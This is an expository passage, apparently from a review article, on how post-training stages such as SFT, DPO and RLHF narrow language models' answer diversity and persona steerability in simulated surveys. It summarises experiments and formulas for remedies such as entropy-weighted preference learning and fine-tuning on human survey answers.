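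The researchers averaged this over random orders of the answers and used the value for the tenth and last answer, a₁₀. Random characters would also give a high a₁₀, so they multiplied it by a measure of coherence, 2^(−h), where h is the average surprise per byte when the scoring model is given each answer alone. They call the curve of a_k values progressive conditional surprise.

They applied the combined score to the four released stages of OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model from the same institute. They used two sets of prompts, one of general requests and one from NoveltyBench that invited varied answers.

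| Prompts | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| NoveltyBench | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

Variety declined at every stage, but the last stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, removed only 1–2% of the base score. Khoriaty and colleagues predicted the declines at SFT and DPO before scoring the answers, but made no prediction about the last stage.

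This pattern resembles that of Olmo 3's Instruct line, where variety also fell at every stage and most at SFT. It differs more from the Think line, where the last stage restored a little variety. OLMo 2 is a different model trained on different data, so its last stage need not have the same effect.

The sizes of the losses are not comparable. The final OLMo 2 model kept about 60% of the base score, compared with 34–38% in Olmo 3, but the surprise measure doesn't fall to zero when variety disappears. Ten paraphrases of the same content scored 0.09 in a test with artificial examples. Khoriaty and colleagues also used a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.6, stopped each answer after 100 tokens and compared only pieces of equal length. They gave the base model the bare prompt and the later models a chat template, so the template could account for some of the first drop.

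The choice of measure can also change which stage appears responsible. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* finds that SFT and reward-based training have different effects on variety in a model's next-token predictions and variety in its finished answers. Khoriaty and colleagues' measure was less accurate than one using embeddings at classifying sets of answers that people had written to be either varied or repetitive. On the task where it did best, it classified 85% of sets correctly, compared with 90% for the embedding measure.

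The surprise measure could also give a high score to a base model that sometimes answers the question and sometimes rambles, even if it offers few sensible alternatives. In the artificial test, coherent answers of five different kinds scored 0.19, but a mixture of coherent and incoherent answers scored 0.41.

### Variety that was only error

A base model's answers may differ because many of them are wrong. If it answers a sum correctly eight times and also gives eight different wrong answers, training that removes the wrong answers reduces variety without losing anything useful.

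Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss comes from removing wrong answers, using six tasks where a program can check the answers. They measured diversity of meaning both across all 16 answers and across only the correct ones. Any decline among the correct answers is genuine narrowing, and they attribute the rest to the removal of errors.

Genuine narrowing, in which correct answers became more alike, made up 83% of the loss of variety on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format. It made up 57–64% on three sets of mathematics problems, and 38% and less than 10% on two programming tasks. The 38% figure, for MBPP, may depend on the method of calculation, because the published average scores imply a share of about two-thirds. Removal of errors explains the rest of the loss, including nearly all of it on the second programming task.

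Opinions can't be split into correct and incorrect answers. A researcher can discard an answer that ignores the question, but can't mark support for a tax as correct and opposition as wrong. Rating answers for quality doesn't solve the problem, because the usual standard is whether they would help a user. One-sided or badly informed answers are faults in an assistant, but real survey respondents give them, so a simulated population should include them.

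### Several views in one answer

Assistants write longer answers than base models, so one answer may contain views that a base model would spread over several. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that combining views in this way, together with the removal of poor answers, largely explains the apparent loss of variety. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions, many of them requests for advice. On the controversial questions, the average answer was 37 words long from the base version and 412 from the chat version.

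For the open-ended questions, Lake and colleagues looked for material in the base model's answers that was missing from the assistant's. GPT-4 rated how much of this material each base answer contained and how helpful the answer was. Base answers that contained a lot of it tended to be unhelpful, so the researchers conclude that the assistant had lost little useful information.

Lake and colleagues then examined positions on the controversial questions, which can all be answered yes or no. They used GPT-4 to classify five answers to each question as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model usually took one side, while the chat version usually presented both and was more consistent across attempts. In their terms, the chat version showed more Overton pluralism (the range of views within one answer) but less distributional pluralism (the range of views across repeated answers).

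Some of this change did not require post-training. Lake and colleagues also gave the base model three examples of questions with good answers, which made it respond more like an assistant. Its answers to the same question then became more alike, closing about a third of the gap to the chat version on the controversial questions and more than half on the open-ended ones. The answers also became longer, which may have affected the measure of similarity, the share of words that two answers have in common. Even so, part of the apparent effect of training may come from answering in the style of an assistant, which a base model can also do when prompted.

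Aggregating views in one answer helps a user who wants to understand a dispute, but it doesn't preserve variety in a survey. Suppose 60% of people support a policy and 40% oppose it. If a model presents both sides every time, a thousand of its answers will contain every argument, but none will support or oppose the policy. A multiple-choice question forces the model to choose one side. If it chooses the same side every time, the variety within its longer answers is of no use to the researcher.

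## Experiments that vary how hard a model is trained

Comparisons of released checkpoints mix the effects of data, method and amount of training. A better test changes only how hard a model is trained, then prompts it to answer from different points of view. Dierking and colleagues ran the most direct experiment of this kind.

These experiments separate two effects. Default collapse means that a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt doesn't ask for any. Steerability loss means that the model becomes worse at adopting another perspective when told to. For example, a model that suggests meat dishes until told the user is vegan has a narrow default but is still steerable. Steerability matters more for simulating people, because a persona prompt always describes someone.

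### Six values and twelve one-sided models

Dierking and colleagues used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and research students checked them. Each question offers two reasonable actions, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. The actions express opposite ends of one of six dimensions from Geert Hofstede's research on cultural differences.

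| Dimension | Low pole | High pole |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Equal voice, questioning authority | Deference to hierarchy |
| Individualism | Loyalty to the group | Personal autonomy |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Flexibility | Predictability and clear structure |
| Achievement | Cooperation and quality of life | Competition and material success |
| Long-term orientation | Past and present commitments | Thrift and persistence for future benefit |
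| Indulgence | Restraint | Freedom to enjoy life |

For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each pole, which gives 12 copies per model and training setting. They trained each copy on roughly 220 to 250 questions. In the training prompts, they named no perspective and asked the model to answer as it normally would. For testing, they held back every question about work and family, plus a third of the questions on the other five topics.

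The experiments used SFT on Llama-3.1, Gemma-4 and GPT-4.1 mini, RLHF on Llama-3.1, and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. At least one of these models, GPT-4.1 mini, was already an assistant, so the experiments show the effect of additional one-sided training rather than of the whole process that turns a base model into an assistant.

The researchers varied training pressure in three ways. They saved copies of the model throughout three passes over the training questions, so later copies had received more training. In RLHF and DPO, they also varied the penalty weight. In RLHF, they introduced disagreement by reversing the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions.

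Dierking and colleagues define β as the inverse of the penalty weight. If β is instead the penalty weight itself, their RLHF settings of 5 to 1,000 become 0.2 to 0.001, their DPO settings of 0.5 to 20 become 2 to 0.05, and a smaller β means more training pressure.

### What more training did

To measure the default, the researchers asked the model which of the two actions it would take and counted how often it favoured the trained pole. To measure steerability, they added a description of one pole and told the model to follow it "without exception", which is much more forceful wording than most persona prompts use. A question counts as steerable only if the model chooses the matching action for both poles. A model that gives the same answer whatever the instruction scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores about 25%.

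The researchers also removed the two options and had the model explain its view in a few sentences. Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated these answers from 1 to 7. In the table, 4 is a balanced answer and 7 is closest to the trained pole in the third column, or to the pole the instruction demanded in the last column.

| Llama-3.1 during SFT | Steerable questions, multiple choice | Free text: default | Free text: told to take the opposing pole |
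|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 88% | 4.00 | 6.28 |
| After 48 updates | 27% | 5.54 | 5.94 |
| After 1,314 updates | 0.7% | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| End of training | 0.9% | 6.09 | 5.12 |

The 48 updates are about a tenth of one pass over the questions. By the end of training, the model chose the trained pole by default on almost every held-out question, up from an average of 50%. It also chose that pole when told to choose the opposite one. The effect carried over to new topics, where about 1% of the questions on work and on family were still steerable. Steerability fell faster when the researchers trained a copy against the starting model's leaning.

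The copies were trained on the full text of each action but tested on the letters A and B, and some ended up giving almost no probability to either letter, which could have distorted the results. But in the six copies that still gave the letters at least 80% of the probability, steerability was no higher than 0.9%.

Steerability declined later and less in free-form answers than in fixed-choice ones. After 1,314 updates, Llama-3.1 almost never chose the opposing action when told to, yet its written answers still leaned towards the opposing pole on average (4.89). GPT-4.1 mini also kept following such instructions in free text for most of its training, and its steerability fell only at the last two checkpoints. Some of the early loss may be a tendency to pick one kind of option rather than an inability to express the other view. That tendency would still damage a simulated survey, since most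 surveys offer fixed options.

### What a weaker penalty did

Under DPO, GPT-4.1 mini's default collapsed almost completely at every penalty weight, but its steerability depended heavily on the weight. Steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2, the strongest penalty, and fell below 25% at β = 0.05. The β = 2 result is the clearest evidence that a model can have a one-sided default and still take the other side when told to.

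In RLHF, the penalty weight also affected the default. Llama-3.1 chose the trained pole on 52% of questions at β = 0.2, 69% at β = 0.05 and at least 86% at every weight of 0.02 or below. Under the strongest penalties, the model mostly kept its initial leaning. The formula for the optimum predicts this kind of threshold. A reward difference of 0.3, well within the range of these reward models, multiplies the odds by about 4.5 at β = 0.2 but by more than three million at β = 0.02.

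Steerability on multiple-choice questions declined during RLHF at every penalty weight, and it declined faster at smaller weights. These measurements are less reliable than those for SFT, because the trained models assigned the two answer letters only 13–41% of the probability on average, down from more than 90% at the start.

Free-form steerability fell with the length of training, from around 6 after 48 updates to between 4.3 and 5.5 at the end. Weaker penalties did not always do more damage, since steerability ended lowest under fairly strong penalties (4.31 at β = 0.1) and was higher under the weakest (5.38 at β = 0.001). A likely reason is that the penalty in these runs covered only the relative probabilities of the two offered actions, so it did nothing to protect the rest of the model's writing. Dierking and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so some differences between settings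 may be due to chance.

### What disagreement in the labels did

Reversing a quarter of the preference labels barely changed the model's default when training pressure was strong. The table shows how often the model chose the trained pole after RLHF.

| Penalty weight | Unanimous labels | 25% reversed | 45% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2 | 52% | 58% | 47% |
| β = 0.001 | 92% | 93% | 70% |

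This resembles the amplification of majorities that Slocum and colleagues derived, but its cause is partly different. Their raters disagree about the same pair of answers, whereas here each question had a single label, and a random subset of these labels was reversed. The reward models mostly learned the majority's rule rather than the exceptions. With 25% of labels reversed, they still scored the majority pole higher on 83–100% of questions, including those on new topics.

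With 45% reversed, the reward models were closer to chance, and the typical difference in reward was 0.01 or less. Even so, training with the weakest penalty turned this slight advantage into a 70% default. Results may differ with real preference data if the people in the minority share a consistent view, because a reward model could learn when that view applies, whereas random reversals contain no such pattern.

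### Unable to recognise a view, or unwilling to give it

A model might fail to follow an instruction because it can't tell which action fits the requested view, or because it can tell but gives its trained answer anyway. To distinguish these cases, Dierking and colleagues gave the model the same questions and descriptions but asked it which action expressed the described pole instead of which action it would take. A question counts as recognised only if the model answers correctly for both poles.

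During SFT, the share of questions on which Llama-3.1 recognized the right action fell from 76% to 11%, at a similar rate to steerability. On most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too. On a smaller set, the model identified the right action but did not choose it when told to. Dierking and colleagues therefore associate the loss of steerability mainly with failed recognition and only to a small extent with refusal.

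The model can fail this test and still know what individualism is. The recognition test uses the same pairs of actions and answer letters, so a strong habit of picking the trained action would produce failures on it as well. The free-text answers support this reading, because the model could still argue for a pole whose action it almost never picked. Steering also does not require recognition. Before training, 88% of questions were steerable but only 76% were recognised, so on at least 12% of questions the model followed both instructions despite failing the recognition test.

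The researchers then trained the collapsed copies of Llama-3.1 on recognition questions alone, with correct answers for both poles. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, both higher than at the start. The models still chose their trained pole by default on 90% of questions, although this fell to 74% in one copy and 35% in another. Free-form steerability also recovered, reaching 6.63 on the seven-point scale, but 13% of the free-text answers were unusable.

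Most of the recovery took few updates, which suggests that the earlier training had suppressed the knowledge rather than erased it. The experiment does not prove that losing recognition caused the loss of steerability. Recognition prompts and steering prompts have similar wording, so the extra training may simply have taught the model to base its choice on the description.

A different kind of test suggests that a model can encode which style of reply is appropriate without using that style. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, studied whether a released assistant, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, varies its style of advice to suit the situation. They fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict from the prompt whether a supportive, challenging or practical reply was appropriate. The probe was 65% accurate,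 but the assistant used the appropriate style in only 31% of its replies. When a challenging reply was appropriate, the probe identified this in 75% of cases, but the assistant gave such a reply in only 5%.

These are styles of advice rather than simulated people. A probe can also find information that the model never uses, and one that read only the input's initial numerical representation was already 60% accurate. Still, asking a model a question is a stricter test than reading its activations, so Dierking and colleagues' models may have retained more about the opposing view than their answers showed.

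### From opposing values to different people

Dierking and colleagues show that a preference learned from ordinary requests can carry over to personas, a question that the mathematics of preference training leaves open. Their training prompts named no perspective, but the trained answer became dominant even when the prompt called for the opposite. If the two opposing perspectives were two simulated people, they would have given suitably different answers to 88% of the questions before SFT and about 1% afterwards. This is a small version of the average persona effect, clearly caused by training.

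A smaller experiment, closer to an opinion survey, used Pew Research Center questions on which majorities of two groups disagreed. The groups were very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans for politics, and atheists and Protestants for religion. The researchers trained models towards one group's answers.

| Held-out questions | Start | After SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
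| Politics: steerable | 46% | 31% | 66% |
| Politics: recognised | 13% | 33% | 64% |
| Religion: steerable | 42% | 32% | 78% |
| Religion: recognised | 14% | 19% | 78% |

Steerability fell again, but by much less than with the cultural values. Recognition, which had previously fallen along with steerability, rose this time. The religious result is weak because it rests on 50 questions.

Even these groups are simpler than the personas in a simulated survey, which may combine a dozen attributes that favour different answers. The test also doesn't measure differences between people in the same group.

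The training was also deliberately one-sided, with no examples that rewarded the model for taking another view. Developers normally train assistants to follow many kinds of instruction, which should help preserve steerability. When the experiment began, GPT-4.1 mini had already gone through OpenAI's post-training and was still highly steerable. The experiment establishes a mechanism that could make simulated people alike, but not how strongly it operates in deployed models.

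Studies of released models give mixed evidence on that question. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) gave models personas that combined a demographic group with a stated position, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending. Among models built on Llama 2, those trained only with SFT wrote statements supporting the assigned position 81% of the time, compared with 88% for DPO models and 90% for RLHF models.

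But the statements for each persona became more alike. Their average difference in meaning fell from 0.52 in the SFT version of a 7-billion-parameter model to 0.43 in the DPO version of the same model. So preference training made these models better at taking an assigned side but less varied in how they represented it.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) found that post-training reduced steerability on a harder kind of task, in which the prompt did not state the desired position. In many of the prompts, the model had to predict a person's next answer from examples of their earlier ones. Across 76 comparisons in three model families, instruction-tuned models were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 and more accurate in 7.

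Some losses were small. On individual answers to the World Values Survey, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points, from about 42%. The instruction-tuned models improved more often than they declined on tests of general ability, so they had not generally lost the ability to use examples.

The two studies are compatible if post-training helps a model adopt a position stated in the prompt but makes it less responsive to indirect evidence about a person. Most persona prompts give attributes or earlier answers rather than the position itself, so Sorensen and colleagues' results are probably the better guide to simulated surveys. But those results cannot show which part of post-training caused the losses.

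### Steadier scores are not the same as fewer people

Training can also reduce the variance of a model's answers without making simulated people more alike. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on personal essays by people with known personality profiles. The models then completed a personality questionnaire as each of 32 types, one for every combination of high and low scores on five traits. Fine-tuning lowered the variance of the answers by about 15–33%.

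Rajput and colleagues interpret this as greater stability across prompt wordings, but their figures do not clearly support that. They report a separate variance for each of three wordings, so no figure measures variation between wordings. If, as they say, the variance is calculated over the 32 personality types, a lower figure could mean that the types had become more alike.

A fall in the total variance of the answers doesn't show whether the types have become easier or harder to tell apart. Suppose differences between types contribute 1.0 to the variance and random variation contributes 0.8, for a total of 1.8. Halving the random variation reduces the total to 1.4, a fall of 22%, and makes the types easier to tell apart. Reducing the differences between types to 0.6 instead gives the same total but makes the types harder to tell apart.

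The accuracy results do not resolve the ambiguity. With or without fine-tuning, no model reproduced all five traits for more than 3 of the 32 types, and guessing would get about one right. The models barely portrayed the intended types even before fine-tuning, so a fall in variance can't show that fine-tuning removed accurate differences between the types.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) report a clearer example of steadier scores. They gave personality questionnaires to six base models and their instruction-tuned versions, repeating each item 27 times with different general-purpose prompts and temperatures. The instruction-tuned models' scores on the five main traits varied 40% less than the base models' scores. The prompts contained no personas, so the drop reflects less noise in a model's default character rather than smaller differences between simulated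 people.

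## What happens when researchers try to restore variety

A remedy changes one possible cause of a model's narrow answers, such as the prompt, the sampling, the training data or the training objective. If the answers stay narrow, that factor was probably not the whole cause. Success is harder to interpret, because a remedy can counteract a cause without removing it. For example, a high temperature makes answers more varied after preference training has narrowed them, but that doesn't show that a low temperature was the original cause.

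The kind of variation that returns also matters. A remedy can raise the spread ratio by making each simulated person less consistent, making people in the same group differ, or widening the gaps between groups.

### Changing the prompt or the sampling

In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) compared personas of increasing detail with simpler ways to vary a model's answers. Seven chat models answered 100 open-ended questions from real users, on subjects such as religion, gender politics and economic systems. Another model split the replies into separate opinions, and Yao measured the average distance in meaning between them. Every level of detail in the table describes the same 20 people and adds to the level above it.

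| Persona | What the prompt adds | Effect on the distance between opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Role | One sentence giving an occupation | Large rise in all seven models |
| Basic | Name, age, race, gender and location | No consistent gain, and a fall in three models |
| Mid | Education, income, marital status, religion and politics | Almost none |
| Pro | A life story of about 150 words | Modest rise in all seven models |

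In most models, the occupation alone produced most of the total gain. Telling the model to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect, nor did raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0. The best of the simple changes, giving the model one of five personality descriptions at each call, achieved about 37% of the gain from an occupation.

Adding personas increased variety more than lengthening their descriptions did. When Yao divided the 20 personas into four groups, 59–82% of the kinds of opinion in one group had no close match in another. Some of this difference is due to chance, since about 30% of the kinds of opinion had no close match even between random halves of the answers the models gave without a persona.

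These results show that an assistant can give answers other than its usual ones, but not that it portrays teachers or nurses accurately, because the measure increases with any spread of opinions, including implausible ones. In the Kempner Institute's comparison, unrelated shuffled text also made answers more diverse, so some of the added diversity from specifying an occupation may come from changing the prompt at all.

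At a temperature of 1, the software samples from the model's own probabilities, so any narrowness in the output must come from those probabilities. A temperature T above 1 raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. In theory, preference training with β = 0.1 raises the raters' odds to the tenth power, so a temperature of 10 would undo this. Such a high temperature is feasible when the answer is one word from a fixed list. In longer text, errors accumulate, and one story that Slocum and colleagues generated at a temperature of just 1.4 broke down into non-words and fragments of code. Even where it works, a higher temperature only makes each simulated person's answers vary more.

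Verbalized Sampling, the remedy that Zhang and colleagues proposed for typicality bias, changes the prompt instead. It asks for several answers with a probability for each, and software can then draw one of them. A collapsed model may have a single most likely joke about coffee, but its most likely response to a request for five jokes is a list of different ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the method increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking directly.

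This implies that post-training had left some of the variety available. It doesn't show that typicality bias had hidden it, because asking for a list would help regardless of why the model favoured one answer. For surveys, the method resembles asking a model to write out the percentages for a whole group, which large assistants do fairly well. It can restore the range of answers in a population, but it doesn't indicate which person should give which answer.

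If missing information were the problem, better-chosen personal details should help. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* tested this with six models and four surveys from Germany and the United States. For each survey, the researchers selected ten questions on which respondents mostly agreed and ten on which they were most divided. Each persona contained five attributes, chosen by one of several methods.

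On average, personas brought the distribution of answers closer to that of humans however the attributes were selected, but the selection method mattered more on questions where opinion was divided. The best methods used existing survey data to find the attributes most closely related to the target question. Letting the models choose the attributes worked less well, and their choices often changed between runs. The relevance of the attributes therefore seems to matter more than a persona's length, which fits Yao's finding that the gains level off early.

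Better information improved the match without any change in training, which supports the idea that scarce information is part of the cause. But the researchers scored only the overall distribution, which could be right even if the model gave those answers to the wrong people. The best methods also require human answers to the target question, which many users of silicon sampling hope to avoid collecting.

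### Training on human answers

If narrowing were inherent to language models, as Xie and Xie argue, training on human answers should not remove it. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested that prediction. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. If q(a) is the probability of answer a,

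C(q) = Σ q(a)².

R is the model's collision probability divided by the human one. A value of 2 means the model has half as many effective options as people do, and a value below 1 means its answers are too varied.

An imperfectly trained model can err in either direction. Let p be the human distribution and b the model's average error over many training runs, so that b = E[q] − p. Expanding the square gives

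E[C(q)] = C(p) + variance of q between runs + Σ b(a)² + 2 Σ p(a)b(a).

The variance and the squared error can only raise the collision probability, which means less variety. Suppose people split 50–50, and half of the training runs produce a 60–40 model and the other half a 40–60 model. The models' average split matches people's, but each model has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50. The last term can be negative and outweigh the other two. If people split 90–10 and every run produces a 70–30 split, the collision probability is 0.58 instead of 0.82, so the models are more varied than people.

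Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the gap between C(p) and C(q) cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence from p to q. A model that learns the human distribution almost perfectly must therefore have almost the right collision probability.

The researchers fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on answers from three surveys: the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt gave a demographic group and a question, and they compared the model's probabilities with the answers of at least 60 people from that group. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the smaller Qwen model's was close to 1. After training on about 3,000 examples, the median for every model on every survey was within 10% of the human level.

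Small training sets could make results worse. The smaller Qwen model's ratio on the General Social Survey rose to 2.22 early in training before recovering. In a test on computer programs, the two Qwen models initially wrote more varied solutions than people did, while the two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Training on human programs moved all four models towards the human level.

This is good evidence against the claim that models must be narrow. It also suggests that imitating examples doesn't narrow a model by itself. Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the variety in Olmo 3's Think line, where two models had written the examples, but the same general method restored variety here with answers from many people. The experiment doesn't show why the models were originally narrow, because enough human data would correct the spread whatever the cause.

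The restored variation lies within demographic groups, where simulated people often differ too little. However, the measure does not depend on which answers are popular, so a 70–30 split and a 30–70 split both have a collision probability of 0.58. The model also draws a new answer each time, so the test does not require a simulated person to keep the same view.

#### More spread but less individuality

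Ahn and colleagues examined how fine-tuning changed predictions about particular people. The Megastudy team had trained GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier survey answers, then used it to predict the same people's answers in new studies. The Twin-2K-500 team had lightly trained GPT-4.1-mini on the records of 500 people. In the table, "signal recovered" is how much of people's stable, question-specific views the predictions captured, measured in percentage points of the variance in individual deviations.

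| Measure | Megastudy: before | Megastudy: after | Twin-2K-500: before | Twin-2K-500: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-specific signal recovered | 4.31 | 1.71 | 5.67 | 0.52 |
| Correlation between simulated and human item means | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Average error in item means (scale of 0–100) | 8.6 | 20.3 | 11.5 | 11.8 |

In the Megastudy, the median spread of the answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human level after training, but the recovered signal, already a small share of the roughly 48 points available, fell by more than half. A researcher who checked only the spread would have called the training a success. The averages also became less accurate, so the training did not simply trade individual accuracy for a better picture of the population.

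Training can also produce gains that don't carry over to new questions. After supervised fine-tuning, Socrates, trained on 170 social science experiments, explained 7.57% of individual deviations in those experiments but only 0.73% in 40 new ones. The version trained with preference optimization explained 3.65% in the training experiments and 1.83% in the new ones. GPT-4o-mini, a different model with no such training, explained 1.50% and 1.77%. Most of what Socrates learned about individuals seems specific to the experiments in its training data.

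Centaur, which was trained on transcripts of psychological experiments, generalized better. On tasks outside its training set, Binz and colleagues found an average improvement of d = 0.28 (standard error 0.10) in predicting people's responses. Ordinary instruction tuning made predictions worse by an average of 0.11. Further training can therefore make a model more or less like people, depending on the training objective.

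Centaur's input included a participant's earlier responses from the same session, unlike that of the simulated respondents in the Megastudy. Its score can also improve when a model learns how people usually respond to a task, how much their responses vary, or how one participant differs from the rest. The gain on new tasks is therefore not evidence that Centaur recovers the question-specific views that the digital twins missed.

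#### Training for many acceptable answers

Spectrum Tuning applies the same idea to a wider range of tasks. Sorensen and colleagues assembled a dataset, Spectrum Suite, of tasks that require a model to adapt to the examples in its prompt, cover many valid answers or match a known distribution. They report that training on it improved all three abilities. To their knowledge, Spectrum Tuning is the first method to match target distributions better than the base models do.

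An improvement over base models suggests that they also misrepresent human variation, perhaps because web text is unrepresentative or because the prompts don't make clear whose answers to produce. If ordinary post-training were the only source of the mismatch, no method should match human variation better than a base model does.

#### Removing something the model has learned

An article in Towards Data Science compares simulated inflation expectations for 2020 with a survey of consumers by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. GPT-4o, Llama-3 and other prompted models gave answers in a narrow range, whereas people's expectations varied widely. Two versions of Llama-3 covered the human range after unlearning, which trains a model to give lower probability to selected material. Their answers were still more concentrated than people's and slightly too high on average.

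One version used gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step to make the model worse at predicting the selected text. The other used negative preference optimization, which treats that text as a rejected answer. Their answers may have ranged more widely because unlearning removed knowledge that most consumers lack. That knowledge could have kept the earlier answers similar, much as nearly all the digital twins knew how many African countries belong to the United Nations. But unlearning can also damage a model more generally, and a damaged model may give scattered numbers that don't reflect anyone's beliefs. The wider range alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

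### Changing the training objective

Slocum and colleagues attribute majority amplification to the KL penalty, which combines two different quantities. One is the entropy of the trained model, H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y). The other is its cross-entropy with the starting model, H(π, π₀) = −Σ π(y) log π₀(y), which is low when the trained model gives answers that the starting model considered likely. Subtracting entropy from cross-entropy gives the KL divergence:

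KL = H(π, π₀) − H(π).

Ordinary RLHF therefore rewards variety and penalizes unusual answers with the same weight, β. Soft Preference Learning gives each its own weight. It maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) + αH(π) − βH(π, π₀).

Grouping the reward with the cross-entropy turns this into Σ π(y)[r(y) + β log π₀(y)] + αH(π). The optimum for an average reward plus α times the entropy is proportional to exp(reward/α), so here

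π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α).

If a share p of raters prefers one answer to another, the result for those two answers is

final odds = (starting odds)^(β/α) × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/α).

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. With α = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the model reproduces the raters' split exactly, so an 80% majority stays at 80%. A developer can set α to 1 and still keep β small, which limits the influence of a lopsided starting model.

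That limited influence is a drawback for simulating people, because the starting model's odds are also the source of the differences between personas. The table applies the formula to the earlier example in which 80% of raters prefer "agree" from both the farmer and the teacher.

| Weights | Farmer agrees | Teacher agrees | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 30% | 70% | 40 |
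| α = 0.1, β = 0.1 (ordinary RLHF) | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | under 0.01 |
| α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 99.85% | 99.94% | 0.09 |
| α = 1, β = 0.1 | 79% | 81% | 3 |
| α = 1, β = 1 (ordinary RLHF, strong penalty) | 63% | 90% | 27 |

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the farmer and the teacher each disagree about a fifth of the time, so the overall answers look reasonably varied. But the two personas now choose their answers with almost the same probabilities. Keeping their differences requires a larger β as well, and this stronger penalty limits how much the model can learn from the rewards.

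#### What Soft Preference Learning achieved

The main experiments measured variety in ordinary text, not in simulated populations. Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral assistant on a public preference dataset and generated 16 replies to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three measures of quality with each of three measures of diversity, and in all nine pairings Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than DPO with a higher temperature. In six, it also beat DPO with every other sampling method they tried.

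In Soft Preference Learning, the ratio α/β acts like a temperature for whole replies and leaves their ranking unchanged. An ordinary temperature changes each word separately, so a long reply has many chances to go wrong. The two are equivalent in theory for a one-word survey answer, so the advantage of Soft Preference Learning should largely disappear there.

More variety still reduced quality somewhat. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems, but variety helped on hard ones when the model had many attempts. On the hardest problems in a set of school problems, Soft Preference Learning matched in 84 attempts what DPO achieved in 128. Soft Preference Learning also improved the match between the model's confidence and its accuracy on factual multiple-choice tests.

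These results support the theory that the weight on entropy affects concentration. They don't show that this weight caused the narrowness of any released assistant, because an entropy bonus would also widen answers that had narrowed for another reason. Reproducing the raters' split also reproduces their mistakes. The raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the preference data, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this may be random error.

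#### Setting a share for each perspective

Dierking and colleagues proposed letting the developer choose how often each perspective should appear. Let p(s) be the share of a model's answers that express perspective s, and q(s) the target share. Their method adds a second penalty to the RLHF objective J, with a weight that can be called κ:

J(π) − κ Σ p(s) log[p(s)/q(s)].

The best solution leaves the relative probabilities of answers within each perspective unchanged, because altering them would lower J without bringing the shares any closer to the target. Only the shares themselves move:

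p*(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(β/(β + κ)) × q(s)^(κ/(β + κ)).

Here p_RLHF(s) is the share that ordinary RLHF would produce. Suppose ordinary RLHF favours one perspective by a million to one at β = 0.1, and the target is an even split. A weight of κ = 0.1 reduces the odds to about 1,000 to one, and κ = 0.9 reduces them to about four to one. As β approaches zero, the less rewarded perspective disappears under ordinary RLHF but keeps a positive share with κ fixed, though this share can still be tiny if the difference in reward is large.

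To apply this, Dierking and colleagues developed stance-distribution matching. One language model classifies prompts by whether they involve the chosen values, and another rates each answer on a scale between two opposing positions. Training then penalizes the difference between the combined ratings and the target.

Researchers ran a preliminary test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in two settings. In each, they rewarded one position on one cultural value and set a target distribution of answers for another. The model moved strongly towards the rewarded position, while its answers on the other value came closer to the target. Reward training can therefore coexist with a more varied default, at least in these settings.

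The method combines ratings across prompts, which limits its use for surveys. A model could meet a target of an even split by always taking the individualist side on half of the questions and the collectivist side on the other half, so every question would have a unanimous answer. Dierking and colleagues consider the combined target more natural for an assistant, since users rarely need it to change its position when they repeat a request. The method also controls only the model's default behavior, so it may not help the model follow a persona. Recognition training restored that ability in their other experiments, but they have not yet combined the two methods.

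### Returning to the base model

The most direct way to remove the effects of post-training is to use a model that never had any. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a base model as a mixture of possible speakers. If c is the conversation so far, u the next message and z the unseen speaker's character, beliefs and mood, then

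p(u | c) = Σ p(u | c, z) p(z | c).

When a conversation reveals little about the speaker, many different speakers could have produced it, so the model's continuations should vary widely. Each further clue narrows the range of likely speakers. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training instead gives the model one consistent voice, whatever the conversation suggests about the speaker.

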